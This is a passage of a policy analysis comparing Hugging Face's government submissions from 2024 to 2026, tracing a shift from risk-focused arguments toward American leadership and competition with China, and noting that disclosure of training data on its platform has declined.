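| NTIA comment, 2024 | Better testing, plus competition | Discussed at length | Not named |
| White House submission, 2025 | American leadership and growth | Not discussed | Not named |
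| Energy Department submission, 2026 | Better science and American dominance | Exceptions for risky releases | Named as a competitor |

The 2025 submission uses the word "leadership" five times, while the company's own text in the 2024 comment never uses it. The 2025 submission also doesn't mention non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which the company had called the most serious and pressing risk a year earlier.

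Some of this change comes from the questions Hugging Face was answering. NTIA asked about risks, the White House about keeping America ahead, and the Energy Department about training scientists. Hugging Face also answered a government request about the security of AI agents in February 2026, so it hadn't stopped working on safety. But it could still have told the White House, the office best placed to act, about the harm it considered most urgent.

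Hugging Face's requests changed much less than its reasons for them. In 2023, 2024 and 2025, it asked for public computing power for researchers, a stronger NIST, better documentation and more money for evaluation. In 2026, it went further than before in accepting limits, allowing "tiered, risk-based exceptions" with delayed or conditional release where there was a security reason, though it didn't say what would count as one.

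The 2026 submission also contains a finding that weakens the older argument about accountability. Hugging Face analyzed more than 850,000 models and found that the share whose developers disclosed the training data fell from nearly 80% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, while the number of models on its platform grew enormously. Competition with China gives developers no obvious reason to disclose more.
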